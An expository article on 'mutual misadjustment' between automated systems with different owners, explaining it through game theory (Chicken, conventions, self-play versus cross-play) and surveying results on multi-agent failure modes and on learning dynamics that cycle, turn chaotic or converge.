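# Mutual misadjustment between automated systems that compete

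## What it means for competing systems to misadjust to each other

Businesses, armed forces and private users leave more and more decisions to automated systems, and these systems increasingly interact with systems that have other owners. A shop's pricing program reacts to a competitor's prices, a trading algorithm reacts to orders from other algorithms, and one firm's negotiating agent bargains with another's. A competitive deployment is a setting in which systems with different owners and partly opposed interests act on one another. The systems are usually designed separately, and often nobody has seen them run together before they first interact.

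Competing systems are mutually misadjusted when each system's response does not fit what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than they would have under another available outcome. Each system may still work just as its owner intended. The fault lies in how their responses fit together, so an owner who inspects only one system may find nothing to repair.

Few researchers use this term. Most write of miscoordination, conflict, coordination failure or unanticipated interaction, words that overlap without meaning quite the same thing.

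### The game of Chicken

This section uses terms from game theory, and the game of Chicken introduces nearly all of them. In it, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or keep going. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one side. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
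| **A presses on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action from what it observes. For a single meeting on the bridge, the policy is "yield", "press on", or some probability of each. For longer encounters, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from everything a system has observed so far to a probability for each possible next action.

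The best response to a given policy is the one that earns the highest payoff against it. In Chicken, A should yield if B presses on, getting 1 rather than 0, and press on if B yields, getting 3 rather than 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no side gains by changing its own policy alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one driver presses on and the other yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either driver would gain by pressing on instead.

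In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If B presses on with probability q, A averages 2 − q by yielding and 3 − 3q by pressing on, and these are equal at q = 1/2. When both drivers press on half the time, neither can do better by changing policy alone, yet each averages only 1.5 and they collide in a quarter of their meetings. A single collision therefore does not prove misadjustment, because policies that fit each other can also produce one by chance.

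Suppose firm A trains its system with a partner in its own laboratory. Over many rounds, the partner settles on yielding and the system on pressing on, and neither could do better by changing alone. Firm B separately trains its own pair and gets the same result. Each firm keeps the system that earned 3 and discards the partner that earned 1. When the two systems meet on the bridge, both press on and get 0. Each system's policy is optimal against its training partner but wrong against its new opponent, against which yielding would have earned 1.

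If both firms had kept the system that yields, the two systems would also have fit poorly, because either could have gained by pressing on. But each would have received 2, which is more than it ever received with its training partner. The definition needs its second condition because poor fit is sometimes harmless or even beneficial.

"I press on, you yield" is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. The standard philosophical account is David Lewis's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses it alongside an older one by David Hume. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on it. The usual modern example is driving on the right. Driving on the left would work equally well, but each driver keeps to the right because the others do.

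Training tends to produce such conventions. In self-play, developers train or test an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, they test it with agents from separate training runs or separate developers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must swerve to avoid colliding. Each self-play run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

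They also use a game with ten levers, in which two players are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles unpredictably on one of the nine, so two players trained separately this way match about one time in nine and average roughly 0.11. If both had aimed for a choice that a stranger could also work out, they would have pulled the tenth lever, the only one with a different payoff, and got 0.9.

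*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) measures the gap between the two kinds of test by pairing every trained model with every other in a grid. The self-play score is the average for models paired with their own training partners, and the cross-play score is the average for all other pairs. The same calculation works for Chicken. If chance decides which model of its pair each firm keeps, self-play averages 2 and cross-play averages 1.5. If both firms always keep the model that presses on, cross-play falls to 0.

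Most of this research concerns tasks in which all players share one reward and have no reason to prefer one convention over another, whereas rivals care which convention prevails. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem when it has several equilibria that nobody can improve on without hurting someone, and the players rank these equilibria differently. In one of their examples, two players must pick the same composer, Bach or Stravinsky. Both picking Bach gives them 4 and 1, both picking Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. A developer who trains for the largest total chooses Bach (5 against 4). One who trains for the best result for the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky. One who maximises the product of the average payoffs has both players follow a coin toss that they can both see, because this gives them averages of 3 and 1.5, with a product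 of 4.5, while either composer alone gives a product of 4. All three principles have respectable defenders. If two companies separately train their negotiating systems on different principles, the systems can end up with nothing, even though neither company made an error that it could have found by examining its own system alone.

Chicken is a little easier because it is symmetric. If the drivers toss a coin and the winner drives on while the loser swerves, each gets a payoff of 2 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the result. This works only if both drivers, or both automated systems, see the same toss.

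### Where the definition stops

Misadjustment differs from a malfunction in one system. A car whose brakes fail will crash no matter who else is on the road. The practical test is to return the system to the partner or the conditions it was built for, where only a malfunction will persist. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction by excluding any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

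Losing to a better opponent does not count as misadjustment either. A driver who yields to one who presses on gets 1 while the other gets 3. The loser may regret this result, but the two together have wasted nothing, because no other cell of the table is better for both.

In a deliberate attack, one side's policy is well adjusted to the other's. A trader who places orders to trick trading algorithms into buying has an accurate model of those algorithms and profits from it. Intent can be hard to infer from behaviour, for instance when language-model agents fight over shared software, but when one side intends the other to fail and gains when it does, it is a security problem.

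Collusion is coordination among competitors that benefits them and harms others, so it is nearly the reverse of misadjustment. Suppose the two drivers are shops, and "yield" means leaving a high price alone while "press on" means undercutting. The shops then earn the 2, 2 in the corner of the table at their customers' expense. Anything that helps rival sellers adjust to each other, such as a shared signal or a longer memory of past prices, may also help them collude.

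### Why pure conflict is the exception

Mutual misadjustment cannot occur in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If one outcome were worse for both sides than another, its payoffs would add up to less, but in a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same amount.

A second convenient property of two-player zero-sum games, as Treutlein and colleagues note, is that all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. An equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent plays. A chess program can therefore train against itself indefinitely without coming to depend on a convention that an unfamiliar opponent could break. The strange style that self-play produces does no harm in these games, and self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker. The protection is weaker with three players because,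 although they cannot all lose at once, two of them can make mistakes together that benefit the third.

Real rivalries are seldom zero-sum, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued that this is true even of war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats pure conflict as a special case that would arise in war only if the war were one of complete extermination. It defines winning as gaining by one's own values, which can mean avoiding damage that neither side wants. A successful labour strike, for example, may be one that never takes place. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) adds that the losses of war are not all recoverable, so both enemies can end up poorer. Schelling did allow that parts of a larger conflict can be zero-sum, such as enciphering messages to keep them secret, or randomising the firing times of missiles so that an enemy cannot predict when their silos will be open.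 A system built for such a task can reasonably treat it as zero-sum, provided that nobody then puts the system in charge of the wider conflict.

In a mixed-motive game, such as Chicken, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two road vehicles that compete for a gap both lose if they crash. Two sellers can both lose from a price spiral, and two states from a war that neither intended. To illustrate how common such games are, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) counts the games in the simplest case, where two players have two actions each. If only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count does not show how often each kind of game occurs in practice, but it fits Schelling's judgement.

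The same work found that about 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. The most famous victories of game-playing AI come from games of pure conflict, the only class of games in which mutual misadjustment is impossible, so they are poor evidence about how systems will fare in a market.

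### Two catalogues of failure

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by what the agents want and what outsiders want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same, or nearly the same, objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ. The report uses the term broadly, for any mixed-motive outcome that could have been improved for at least one agent without making any other agent worse off. In the game of Chicken, only the collision meets this definition. Collusion is cooperation where society would prefer competition.

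Mutual misadjustment can be a form of miscoordination or of conflict. It can be miscoordination even when the systems have different owners. Two self-driving cars from rival makers, for example, have far more to lose from a crash than to gain from getting slightly ahead. Conflict also includes cases where neither side has misadjusted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Each side is already making its best response to the other, so the bad outcome comes from the incentives, and better knowledge of the opponent would not help.

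In a small experiment in the report, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers created the mismatch deliberately, the result shows how much harm a mismatch can do, but not how often one would arise.

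Alongside the three failure types the report lists seven risk factors that can bring them about:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- weaknesses in multi-agent security

Some events fit the report's factors better than its three failure types. For example, the report lists the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any of the failure types.

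Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems grow more capable, since better communication and better reasoning about others both help. When agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because nobody has a reason to lie. Even then, communication doesn't help when a decision must be made in a split second. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively. In the game of Chicken, for example, both drivers want to say "I am pressing on" and be believed, so the announcement alone does little to settle who swerves.

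In an earlier paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) lists five modes of multi-agent failure, starting from the models inside the agents. A multi-agent failure, in his definition, occurs when an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own results because of what other agents do. This is broader than mutual misadjustment because only one party has to suffer, and malice may or may not be involved.

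| Mode | What happens | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state that at least one did not anticipate | No |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible | No |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model | Yes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent feeds a victim false or selected evidence | Yes |
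| Goal co-option | An opponent alters the machinery a victim runs on or relies on | Yes |

Accidental steering is easiest to see in a threshold model where each agent controls one quantity and tries to raise it. Everyone benefits from the total up to a limit, but past the limit the total counts against everyone. If the limit is 10 and two agents each go from 4 to 6, each agent's own quantity improves, but the total rises from 8 to 12, so the common result drops from 8 above the baseline to 12 below it. Fishing fleets in separate waters can exhaust a shared stock this way when each watches only its local catch.

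In one model of coordination failure, agents waste money by bidding too much for shares of a fixed resource. They also need money to use the shares they win, and bidding leaves them with less of it, so they would all gain if they all bid less.

Manheim attributes all five modes to models that do not fully account for the behaviour of other agents. He argues that every model simplifies, and that other agents are especially hard to simplify safely because they are modelling too. For example, even without betting, two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations, and the three-player game has about 3.3 × 10¹⁵. With betting, a player must also estimate what can be learned from the others' bets and what the others want those bets to suggest. Manheim concludes from this that the preconditions for failure are always present once enough uncoordinated agents interact in a complex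 system.

A simplified model makes failure possible, but many crude models are good enough. A driver, for example, needs to know which side of the road others use but very little about their thoughts. Simplification matters when it leaves out the particular fact on which the joint outcome depends. This can happen even when the systems are simple. The two systems on the bridge have only two actions each, and they collide because each has one wrong expectation.

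### Systems that learn, systems that are frozen, and fixed rules

How long a wrong expectation lasts depends partly on whether the agents keep learning after deployment. Two agents that keep learning may correct a bad match, or they may adapt to each other's changes and end up in a new one. Other agents keep a fixed policy after training. Research on zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a stranger without any joint practice, studies such fixed agents almost by definition. In the version that *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) sets out, agents may not change their policies when they meet unseen partners. The same paper distinguishes cross-play between agents from different runs of one training method from cross-play between agents trained by different methods. Rival companies will usually use different methods, and they cannot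 count on having agreed on a learning rule before training separately, as the parties do in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025).

Fixed-rule systems never learned at all. People wrote their policies, and experience does not alter them.

A policy that never changes can still react, because it takes past observations as input. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), a study built on a cooperative card game, notes that agents can adapt to each other within a long episode, without retraining. For example, "press on the first time, and yield after a collision" is a fixed policy. A driver who follows it will get past a stubborn opponent after one crash, but two drivers who both follow it will crash once and then keep yielding to each other.

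Competing systems that react to each other are not necessarily safe, either. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that did not learn and set their prices by fixed linear formulas. Each responded to the other at every step, and together they raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

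## What game theory proves about systems that adapt to one another

The two Amazon formulas stayed the same while the price climbed, but a system that keeps learning after deployment also changes its own formula, in response to a rival that may be changing too. Game theorists have studied pairs of such learners since the 1950s, mostly in small games. They have proved a good deal about when the learners' behavior stabilizes and what still holds on average when it doesn't.

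### A moving target

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. The proofs that such a learner eventually finds its best policy assume a Markov decision process, an environment in which the same action in the same situation always has the same probabilities of leading to each reward and each next situation, so more experience gives better estimates. A rival that learns breaks this assumption, because its policy is part of the learner's environment and keeps changing. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that the theorem for a single learner then no longer applies.

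Suppose that the two drivers in the game of Chicken start by pressing on one time in five. Each finds that pressing on gives an average payoff of 2.4 and yielding gives 1.8, so each presses on more often. By the time both press on four times in five, pressing on averages 0.6 and yielding 1.2, and each driver's overall average has fallen from 1.92 to 0.72. Each driver relied on accurate records of the other's past behaviour, but that behaviour had since changed.

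A game with one number per player shows the effect exactly. One player chooses x, the other chooses y, and the first pays the second the product xy. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, since neither player can then gain by moving alone. Both learn by gradient steps: each moves its number a little in the direction that would help if the other stood still. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so the updates are

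x' = x − ηy
y' = y + ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

x'² + y'² = (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)²
= x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x²
= (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so the squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + η² at every step, wherever the players start. With η = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, and the distance doubles when its square quadruples, after ln 4 / ln 1.01, or about 139 steps. The players circle the equilibrium roughly once every 63 steps, and each circuit leaves them about 37 per cent farther from it.

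The rule works for a single learner. If y stays at 1, the first player lowers x by 0.1 at every step until it reaches the edge of its permitted range, which is its best response. The rule fails when both players move. Smaller steps only slow their drift away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.01, their distance from it takes about 13,900 steps to double. If the players take turns instead of moving together, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so they neither escape from the equilibrium nor converge to it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they trace a circle around it.

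### Learners that never settle

Plain gradient steps may be a bad method, so theorists have looked for rules that do better, and for limits on all rules of a given kind. One of the oldest such rules is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium. They also converge when two players have two actions each, and some theorists conjectured that they always would. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in which each player has three actions. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

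| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time. Suppose they start at row 1, column 1. The column player earns nothing there and eventually moves to column 3. The row player then earns nothing and eventually moves to row 3, after which the column player moves to column 2. They pass through six squares this way and return to the start.

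The players switch less and less often because each responds to the whole record, and a longer record takes more contrary evidence to outweigh. In this game each stay eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each lap takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The frequencies therefore never settle, and approach a closed loop that does not pass through the equilibrium. Shapley proved that the frequencies fail to converge in a class of games with a similar ordering of payoffs, regardless of how the players break ties or whether they move together or in turn. He thought fictitious play could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition, which mixed-motive games have.

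Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced such failures to what the players know. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Competing firms are usually in this position, since a seller can see a rival's prices but not the costs and targets behind them.

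Their theorem concerns families of games that each have exactly one equilibrium, so the players cannot fail by aiming at different ones. They give an example of a game for which no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium throughout any such family that contains the game and all its close neighbours. The
 theorem does not require players to be rational or even to try to raise their payoffs. It applies to smooth, deterministic rules that operate in continuous time and depend on current strategies but not past ones. Small displacements from equilibrium must also shrink exponentially.

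Their three-player example shows why this is impossible. Each player has two actions and gains by choosing differently from the next player in a circle. Each player's payoffs include a number close to 1 that varies from game to game. At equilibrium, player 1 must randomise to leave player 3 indifferent between its two actions, so player 1's correct probability depends on the number in player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule cannot use. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), which revisits the proof, describes this number as a hidden parameter that controls the equilibrium.

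Some game in the family has its equilibrium with player 1 at 0.51 and players 2 and 3 at one half, so player 1 must stay put at that point. Player 1 cannot distinguish that game from the one whose equilibrium is one half for everybody, so it must stay put there too, even though 0.51 is then an error. The same is true of the other two players, so no player directly corrects their own error. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix that describes how small displacements evolve. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the growth rates of the displacements, and they add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero. They therefore cannot all be negative, so the equilibrium is not stable in the required sense.

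*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled players can be sure of reaching an equilibrium, in games that have one, if they remember the last two rounds and sometimes act at random. Without randomisation, remembering only the last round is not enough to guarantee this. One rule that works is for each player to repeat an action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise to pick at random. This amounts to a blind search that stops when it hits an equilibrium. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations to search, so the guarantee is of little use to a firm that loses money in every round of the search.

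### Cycling without regret

Having no regret is a more modest goal than reaching equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the others' actual moves and what the player earned, averaged over time. A learning rule has no regret if this difference shrinks to zero or below. "Follow the regularised leader" is a large family of rules that achieve this. At each moment, the player adds up what every action would have earned so far and chooses the mix of actions whose total, minus a penalty, is highest. The penalty keeps the player from relying entirely on the action that would have earned the most so far. Different penalties yield different well-known algorithms.

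In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two such learners playing a zero-sum game in continuous time. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it also holds in networks of competitors who play zero-sum games in pairs.

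The proof tracks the differences between each player's running totals for different actions, instead of the players' strategies. The learning process preserves volume in the space of these differences, because the payoff of an action depends on what the rival does and not on how often the player itself uses that action. A cloud of starting points can therefore stretch and bend, but it can never shrink to a point. A second quantity also stays constant, much as the distance does in the xy game with infinitely small steps, and it prevents the differences from growing without limit. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, for the motion of planets, that bounded motion that preserves volume almost always keeps returning close to where it started, and his theorem applies here too.

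If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the learners gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomisation. Real algorithms move in steps, which can change this behaviour. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compared three step-by-step models that become identical as the steps shrink. With steps of ordinary size, the three can behave drastically differently, even in symmetric games with two actions each.

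### A game whose equilibria no rule can isolate

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof depends on players not knowing one another's payoffs. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022; journal version 2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved a limit that holds even when players disclose their payoffs. They showed that no continuous, deterministic rule without memory can always lead players to an equilibrium, whatever information it uses.

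The theorem depends on a strict notion of convergence. A point is "chain recurrent" if the players can return to it, perhaps with the help of arbitrarily small nudges such as rounding errors. Full convergence to equilibrium means that the chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria, so the players cannot linger or circle anywhere else. In at least one game with two players and three actions each, no rule achieves this.

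In that game the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole in the middle, while the space of all pairs of strategies is a solid block with none. If every point in the block flowed into the loop and stayed there, the two shapes would have to share certain topological features, including the number of holes. They don't, so some points must never settle into the loop.

The same argument covers approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the researchers' calculations extend it to amounts of up to about 0.09. The result for approximate equilibria also holds when the payoffs change slightly, so it does not depend on exact payoff values.

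The exact version of the theorem depends on a loop of equilibria, a coincidence that almost any small change of payoffs destroys. In games without such coincidences, a suitable rule is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. It fails the 2022 test in the looped game only because nudges can carry the players around the loop through points that are not equilibria. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there is a game in which every rule fails to reach an equilibrium.

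The walk is impractical because the players must know the equilibrium before they start. Biggar and colleagues proved that if every step of such a walk were easy to compute in all games, then finding a Nash equilibrium would be easy too, contrary to what most computer scientists believe. They proved a similar result for a subtler family of rules, and conjecture that it holds for every rule that always converges. They also showed why this conjecture may be hard to prove. The usual technique treats the rule as a black box and queries it, but they describe convergent rules for which any reasonable number of queries yields no useful information.

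### When learning becomes chaotic

Unlike a cycle, a chaotic system can't be predicted far ahead, because small differences at the start keep growing, even though the rule contains no randomness. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two players who each adjusted how often they made each move. In the zero-sum version, some starting points led to regular orbits and others to chaotic ones. When the payoffs did not cancel out, they found chaotic transients, which are stretches of irregular play that eventually end.

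*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* attributes the orbits in the zero-sum version to the learners' perfect memory, which makes their motion resemble that of a machine without friction. Gradual forgetting acts like friction, and the pair can then fall into a stable cycle, alternate between calm and turbulence, or settle into chaotic motion that attracts nearby paths.

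Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves. Their players used experience-weighted attraction, a rule from behavioural economics that keeps a score for each move, gives less weight to older experience and favours moves with high scores. Over a large range of settings, the strategies never converged. The chaos could have so many dimensions that the strategies were effectively random, so a rival could predict little about them.

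*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the work beyond two players. The larger the ratio of players' preference for high scores to their rate of forgetting, the more likely complex behaviour becomes. Adding players also makes it more likely. In competitive games, where payoffs tend to oppose, the players' behaviour cycles or becomes chaotic, while in cooperative games, where payoffs tend to agree, it settles at any one of many different points. Either outcome is possible for rivals whose interests partly overlap.

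These games have random payoff tables, so the share of them that are chaotic is not an estimate of the share of markets that are chaotic. But they do show that learners can fail to converge even in games that weren't specially built to cause this. A long memory and a strong response to past success also look like good qualities when a developer tests a learner alone.

### What learners can still count on

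The no-regret guarantee holds even when the other players keep adapting, because it assumes nothing about them. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that their continuous-time learners have regret of at most a constant divided by t after time t. In discrete rounds, worst-case regret shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

When all players have no regret, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria on average. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues start from this folk result. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play, possibly coordinated, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. One example is tossing a coin to decide who drives on in Chicken.

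A no-regret guarantee is also compatible with severe mutual misadjustment. Suppose that a third of the meetings end with A yielding to B, a third with B yielding to A, and a third in a collision. Each driver averages 4/3. Against the same moves by B, A would also have averaged 4/3 by always yielding, and only 1 by always pressing on. The same is true for B, so neither driver has any regret, even though the coin toss would have given each of them an average of 2.

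Regret is also calculated with the rival's past moves held fixed. If a driver had always pressed on, B might have learned to yield, but the calculation leaves out that possible benefit.

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct learners whose regret falls at the best possible rate while all of them play strictly dominated actions in every round. An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the others do. This can happen because regret compares a player's record with that of a single fixed action. A player who rotates among several bad actions in step with the others may do better than any fixed action would have, even though a better action was available in every round.

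A stronger standard, swap regret, closes this gap by measuring how much the player would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Piliouras and colleagues show that low swap regret does not guarantee stability. They describe six-player games with two actions per player in which swap regret vanishes at the optimal rate and every player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, yet play is chaotic throughout. This behavior requires starting points with an exact symmetry, which random starting points would almost never have. In simulations where the symmetry was slightly broken, the players still did not settle. They moved into different cycles, and tiny differences in the starting point determined which one.

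In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learners' average strategies converge to equilibrium, even when the strategies themselves cycle endlessly. The xy game with infinitely small steps shows how both can happen. There y changes at a rate equal to x, so the average of x up to time T is the total change in y divided by T. Because x and y move around a circle, y can never change by more than the diameter, so the average of x shrinks towards zero while x keeps swinging. Outside zero-sum games, averages can mislead. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) studied a version of fictitious play that gives more weight to recent rounds. In some games, average play settles while the strategies keep cycling, but the point it reaches is conceptually distinct from a Nash equilibrium.

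A rival in any case meets the current policy and not the average, so researchers have looked for updates whose current policies converge. The simplest change to gradient steps is to extrapolate, by using twice the current slope minus the previous one. Writing y₋₁ and x₋₁ for the values one step earlier, the optimistic update in the xy game is

x' = x − 2ηy + ηy₋₁
y' = y + 2ηx − ηx₋₁

With η = 0.1 the players now spiral inwards, and after a brief start the distance from equilibrium halves about every 137 steps. The correction anticipates where the rival is going, but both players have to make it. If one extrapolates and the other keeps to plain gradient steps, the pair still drifts outwards, with the distance doubling about every 13,600 steps. A firm cannot choose its competitor's update rule, so it cannot ensure convergence just by adopting the correction itself.

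Much of the theoretical work of 2025 and 2026 concerns how fast such convergence can be when the players know little. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied zero-sum games in which each player sees only its own reward after each round, and neither the payoff table nor the rival's action. Average strategies can then approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds. They proved that if the strategies actually played must converge, no uncoupled method can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4), and they built methods that essentially reach this limit. Leaving constants aside, reducing the error to one per cent takes ten thousand rounds at the faster rate and a hundred million at the slower one.

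Learning is slower because, near equilibrium, each player makes the other almost indifferent between actions, so each learns very little about which action is better. If the players could see each other's actions, the faster rate would return. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) reaches the T^(−1/4) rate for a wider class of zero-sum problems, in which the players choose from general convex sets.

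Another approach converts guarantees about players' average strategies into guarantees about their current ones. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private and plays the running average of its outputs. When payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, players can work out from their own payoffs the information their private algorithms need. Their current strategies then have the guarantee that the averages had. The method needs no communication, but every player must adopt it. Even for the simplest zero-sum games, the best attainable speed of convergence is not yet fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

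Most of the step-by-step guarantees cover zero-sum games, in which mutual misadjustment cannot occur. Hart and Mas-Colell's work suggests that the guarantees are concentrated there because a player in a zero-sum game who knows its own payoffs also knows its rival's. No comparable general result exists for the mixed-motive games that most commercial rivals play.

### Converging on different equilibria

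Learners that converge can still fail when they meet a partner they did not train with, because most convergence theorems guarantee an equilibrium without specifying which one. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken train together by gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and A starts by pressing on 50.5 per cent of the time and B 49.5 per cent. A gains a little by pressing on more often, since B yields slightly more than half the time, and B gains a little by yielding more often. Each step widens the gap between them by 2 per cent, and after about 233 steps A always presses on and B always yields. If their starting values were swapped, A would end up always yielding and B always pressing on.

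The convention that a training run produces therefore depends on chance differences in initialisation. The third equilibrium, in which both drivers press on half the time, is the only symmetric one, and strangers would do better with it than with a collision. But any difference between the drivers pushes them away from it. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in effectively all games, the regularised learners described above are not stable at any equilibrium in which a player randomises.

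A game can have many Nash equilibria. The ten-lever game from the previous section has 1,023, one for each set of levers over which both players might randomise, and only ten of them involve no randomising. Game theorists have proposed many criteria for choosing among equilibria, but Biggar and colleagues conclude that there appears to be no way to choose that is both principled and feasible to compute. Even a good criterion would help only if rival developers adopted the same one.

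Continued learning can sometimes repair a mismatch. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, showed that fictitious play can fail even where the players mainly need to coordinate. Players who eventually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random coordinate in the long run with probability one. Forgetting lets them abandon a failed pattern, and the random moves break the symmetry that kept them in it. Forgetting also helped in the random games, where it made complex behaviour less likely. But the players must keep learning while they play each other, and they suffer losses from every mismatch until they succeed.

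### What the proofs leave out

Many systems stop learning before they meet a rival, so the cycling theorems apply only to their training. When training cycles, the policy a developer gets depends on when they stop the run. Two frozen policies from separate runs cannot adapt to each other through further training, but they can still be badly matched, and only experiments can show how much harm such mismatches do.

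The proofs also concern small games in which a strategy is a short list of probabilities. A policy that chooses between two actions after each of only twenty possible observations already has more than a million deterministic versions, and practical systems distinguish far more situations than that. Developers store such policies in neural networks, and several of the positive results do not easily extend to policies stored this way. Fiegel and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to average them. The impossibility theorems establish only that a bad game exists, which leaves open whether a particular market or road resembles it.

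Learners can earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium, so a proof that they cycle does not show that they are harmed. In Shapley's game, the players cycle through six squares. On each square, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their combined payoff is 1 in every round. At the equilibrium, which they never reach, it would average only 2/3. By the definition in the previous section, their failure to converge is therefore not misadjustment.

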